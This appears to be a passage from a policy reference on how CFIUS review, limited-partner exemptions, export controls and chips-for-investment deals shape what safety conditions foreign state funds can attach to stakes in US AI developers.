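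The law firm Cooley recommends that foreign investors in sensitive companies accept only ordinary economic rights, tax documents and general financial reports, so they could see a revenue figure but not an engineering roadmap. Cooley admits that this can be commercially awkward, because venture investors normally want to attend meetings and help the founders. It also warns that the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States's view of a deal depends in practice on which country the investor comes from, even where the legal test does not name any country.

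These limits match what Amodei wanted from Gulf investors, and they also discourage safety conditions. The table applies the three tests to a state fund that buys 1% of a developer, assuming the developer works with critical technology.

| What the fund receives | Could CFIUS review the stake? |
|---|---|
| Shares, votes and annual accounts | No |
| An observer seat on the board | Yes |
| Unpublished details of how the developer trains its models | Yes |
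| A veto over the release of a dangerous model | Very likely |
| A promise that an outside evaluator will test each model and publish a pass or fail | Probably not |

The sample safety covenant near the start of this reference would be a problem for a foreign fund because only the named investor may waive the test, which gives that investor a say in whether the developer releases an untested model. A foreign fund could instead leave the waiver to an independent evaluator and ask for results only when they become public. The fund would lose some control over enforcement, but the developer would still have to run the test, and the fund would be more likely to avoid a review.

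### Foreign limited partners

A foreign state can also invest in a developer through an American venture fund. The 2018 law exempts a foreign limited partner in such a fund from review, even if it sits on the fund's advisory committee, as long as an American general partner manages the fund and the foreign partner stays passive. The foreign partner must not be able to control the fund, approve or block its investments, or choose or dismiss the general partner on its own, and it must not receive non-public technical information about the companies the fund invests in.

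According to Cooley, a fund can lose its American status if it is organised abroad under foreign control, has foreign managers, or is in effect controlled by a foreign limited partner. Cooley illustrates the third case with a Delaware fund that has American managers but whose only limited partner is a sensitive foreign investor. That investor might be able to change the fund's contract or remove its manager, and the committee would be unlikely to ignore this just because the fund was formally American. Several unrelated foreign partners without special rights would be much less of a concern.

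Suppose QIA supplied 10% of an American venture fund that backed AI developers. Like an American pension fund, it would have no vote at those developers. If it asked the fund's manager to consult it before investing in any developer without a safety policy, it would probably keep its CFIUS exemption, because the manager could ignore its advice. If it asked for a veto over such investments, it could lose the exemption. An American pension fund could have the same veto without any concern about CFIUS, so foreign limited partners have even less freedom than American ones to ask for safety terms.

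#### The evidence on Chinese limited partners

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), which favours tougher policies towards China, estimated in *The Weaponization of Capital* (2022) that Chinese investors had taken stakes worth more than $7.4 billion in American private equity and venture funds over ten years. The investors included China Investment Corporation, the country's largest sovereign wealth fund. The total had kept growing after the 2018 law. FDD considers the figure a low estimate because American funds do not have to disclose their limited partners.

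The sum averages $740 million a year, less than a tenth of what American pension funds awarded to venture capital in 2025. FDD worries more about what the investors might learn than about how much they invest. It argues that information rights can now be as valuable as board seats once were, and wants the committee to review limited partners who gain indirect access to important technologies. It also cites a Harvard Business School study of foreign investment in American start-ups between 1974 and 2015, which concluded that the risk that knowledge would leak might justify making such investments more expensive.

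FDD did not show that this had happened. It calls the weaknesses "largely theoretical" and says that the industry's secrecy makes firm conclusions difficult. It also says that limited partners' stakes are not subject to CFIUS review. That is too broad, because the exemption covers only passive stakes. Its figures stop in 2022 and do not separate AI from other industries, so they can't show how much Chinese money reached OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

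ProPublica reported in 2025, based on court testimony, that SpaceX accepted Chinese investors if they used investment vehicles in places such as the Cayman Islands. SpaceX did not yet own xAI, so these were investments in a rocket company, but they show how hard it can be to tell from a list of shareholders where the money came from.

FDD also wanted the Securities and Exchange Commission to make private funds report limited partners with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. After the 2024 appeals court ruling on private funds, Congress would probably have to pass a law for that.

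### Faster review for known investors

In February 2026 Treasury asked for comments on a Known Investor Program, in which frequent foreign investors would give CFIUS information about themselves in advance so that the committee could review their deals more efficiently. Joining would be voluntary and would not guarantee approval of any deal. PolicyRisk's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) summarises the plan.

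An investor would need to have submitted at least three deals to the committee in the past three years, with a completed review of at least one, and to expect to submit another within 12 months. The plan would exclude investors with close ties to countries that the United States treats as adversaries, such as China. It would bar an investor, for example, if adversary governments or companies on certain American blacklists held more than 10% of it, or if more than half its employees worked in adversary countries. None of these rules would exclude a fund just because a Gulf state owns it.

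The questionnaire would cover the investor's owners, directors, finances, cybersecurity, earlier filings and investments connected to adversary countries. PolicyRisk's summary includes no question about AI safety.

The plan would suit state funds that often ask for real influence, because those funds have to file. A fund that keeps all its stakes passive might never file three deals and so could not join. Faster reviews would also make it easier to ask for a board observer or a veto. A state fund could then ask for a stronger safety condition, but a fund that wanted a developer's technical secrets would benefit too, so the committee would have to tell the two kinds of fund apart.

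### Export controls and foreign investors

Export controls affect who can invest in American companies as well as what Americans may send abroad. The "critical technologies" in the CFIUS rules are mostly items on American export control lists. If the Commerce Department adds a technology to its list, more companies can fall within the rules on minority stakes.

The lists also help decide when an investor must file. Most filings are voluntary, but a foreign investor has to file at least 30 days before closing if it will get control or one of the three kinds of rights, and the developer would need an export licence to send its critical technology to that investor. Suppose a certain chip design needed a licence for the United Arab Emirates but not for Singapore. MGX would have to file before taking an observer seat at a developer that had produced the design, while GIC could take the same seat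 without a mandatory filing. Failing to file can cost as much as the whole investment. (A separate rule requires some state-owned investors to file before they buy 25% or more of a sensitive business, far more than any state fund is known to own of Anthropic or OpenAI.)

Export law can also apply to dealings with a foreign investor when nothing crosses a border. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreigner in California, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. A developer might therefore need a licence before letting a foreign fund's observer read a detailed report on how a model was trained. The developer could also use this rule as an excuse to withhold a report on a model's dangerous abilities.

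It has been unclear how far these rules cover AI models themselves. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the unpublished weights of the largest models (those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations) to the control list. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule.

The Commerce Department then used its export powers against Anthropic in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the department barred foreign nationals from using the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic took both offline. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the models returned on 1 July. The order did not restrict share ownership, so GIC, MGX and QIA could keep their stakes.

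Foreign investors could still lose money from such an order. Fortune asked whether Anthropic's valuation took into account that the government could switch off its main product overnight. No investor in Anthropic is known to have a similar power. If the government put such models on the control list permanently, their developers would clearly count as critical technology businesses. A foreign investor that wanted more than a passive stake would then often have to file with the government before investing.

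### Chips in exchange for investment

CFIUS screens Gulf money for risks, but other parts of the US government have worked to attract it. The Gulf states want advanced American AI chips and need export licences to get them, so the US government has been able to ask for investment in return.

During Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates agreed on a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported that a preliminary deal could let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. According to the White House, the Emirates promised to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in their own country.

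The first licences took several months. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had approved some Nvidia exports to the Emirates after the country made plans to invest an equal amount in the United States. In November the department authorised G42 and HUMAIN each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. Kurko had already reported that HUMAIN planned to buy 18,000 of these chips.

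Dollar-for-dollar matching gives a Gulf state a reason to invest in America beyond the financial return. If a $2 billion chip purchase depends on a $2 billion American investment, the state might accept a lower return to get the chips. Much of the money will probably go into data centres, which is where developers spend most of their own money. If a Gulf state pays for a data centre, the developer has to raise less from investors who might set conditions.

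The US government attached security conditions to the approvals to keep China from getting the chips or access to them. An earlier deal suggests that a Gulf company will make expensive changes to get American technology. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. The US government could also have made chip licences depend on outside safety tests for any large model trained on the chips. G42 and HUMAIN would have found this hard to refuse, because no other country made chips as good in the quantities they wanted.

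Critics also question whether security was the only consideration. The minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee pointed to World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that Trump and his sons launched in September 2024. Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs MGX, reportedly signed a deal to buy 49% of it four days before Trump's inauguration. G42, a company close to MGX, was among those that received chip approvals ten months later. The deal gives a foreign government a possible financial means of influencing the officials who decide on its chips and investments, although the timing does not prove that the purchase affected the approvals. An American pension fund that wants a safety condition has nothing similar to offer those officials.
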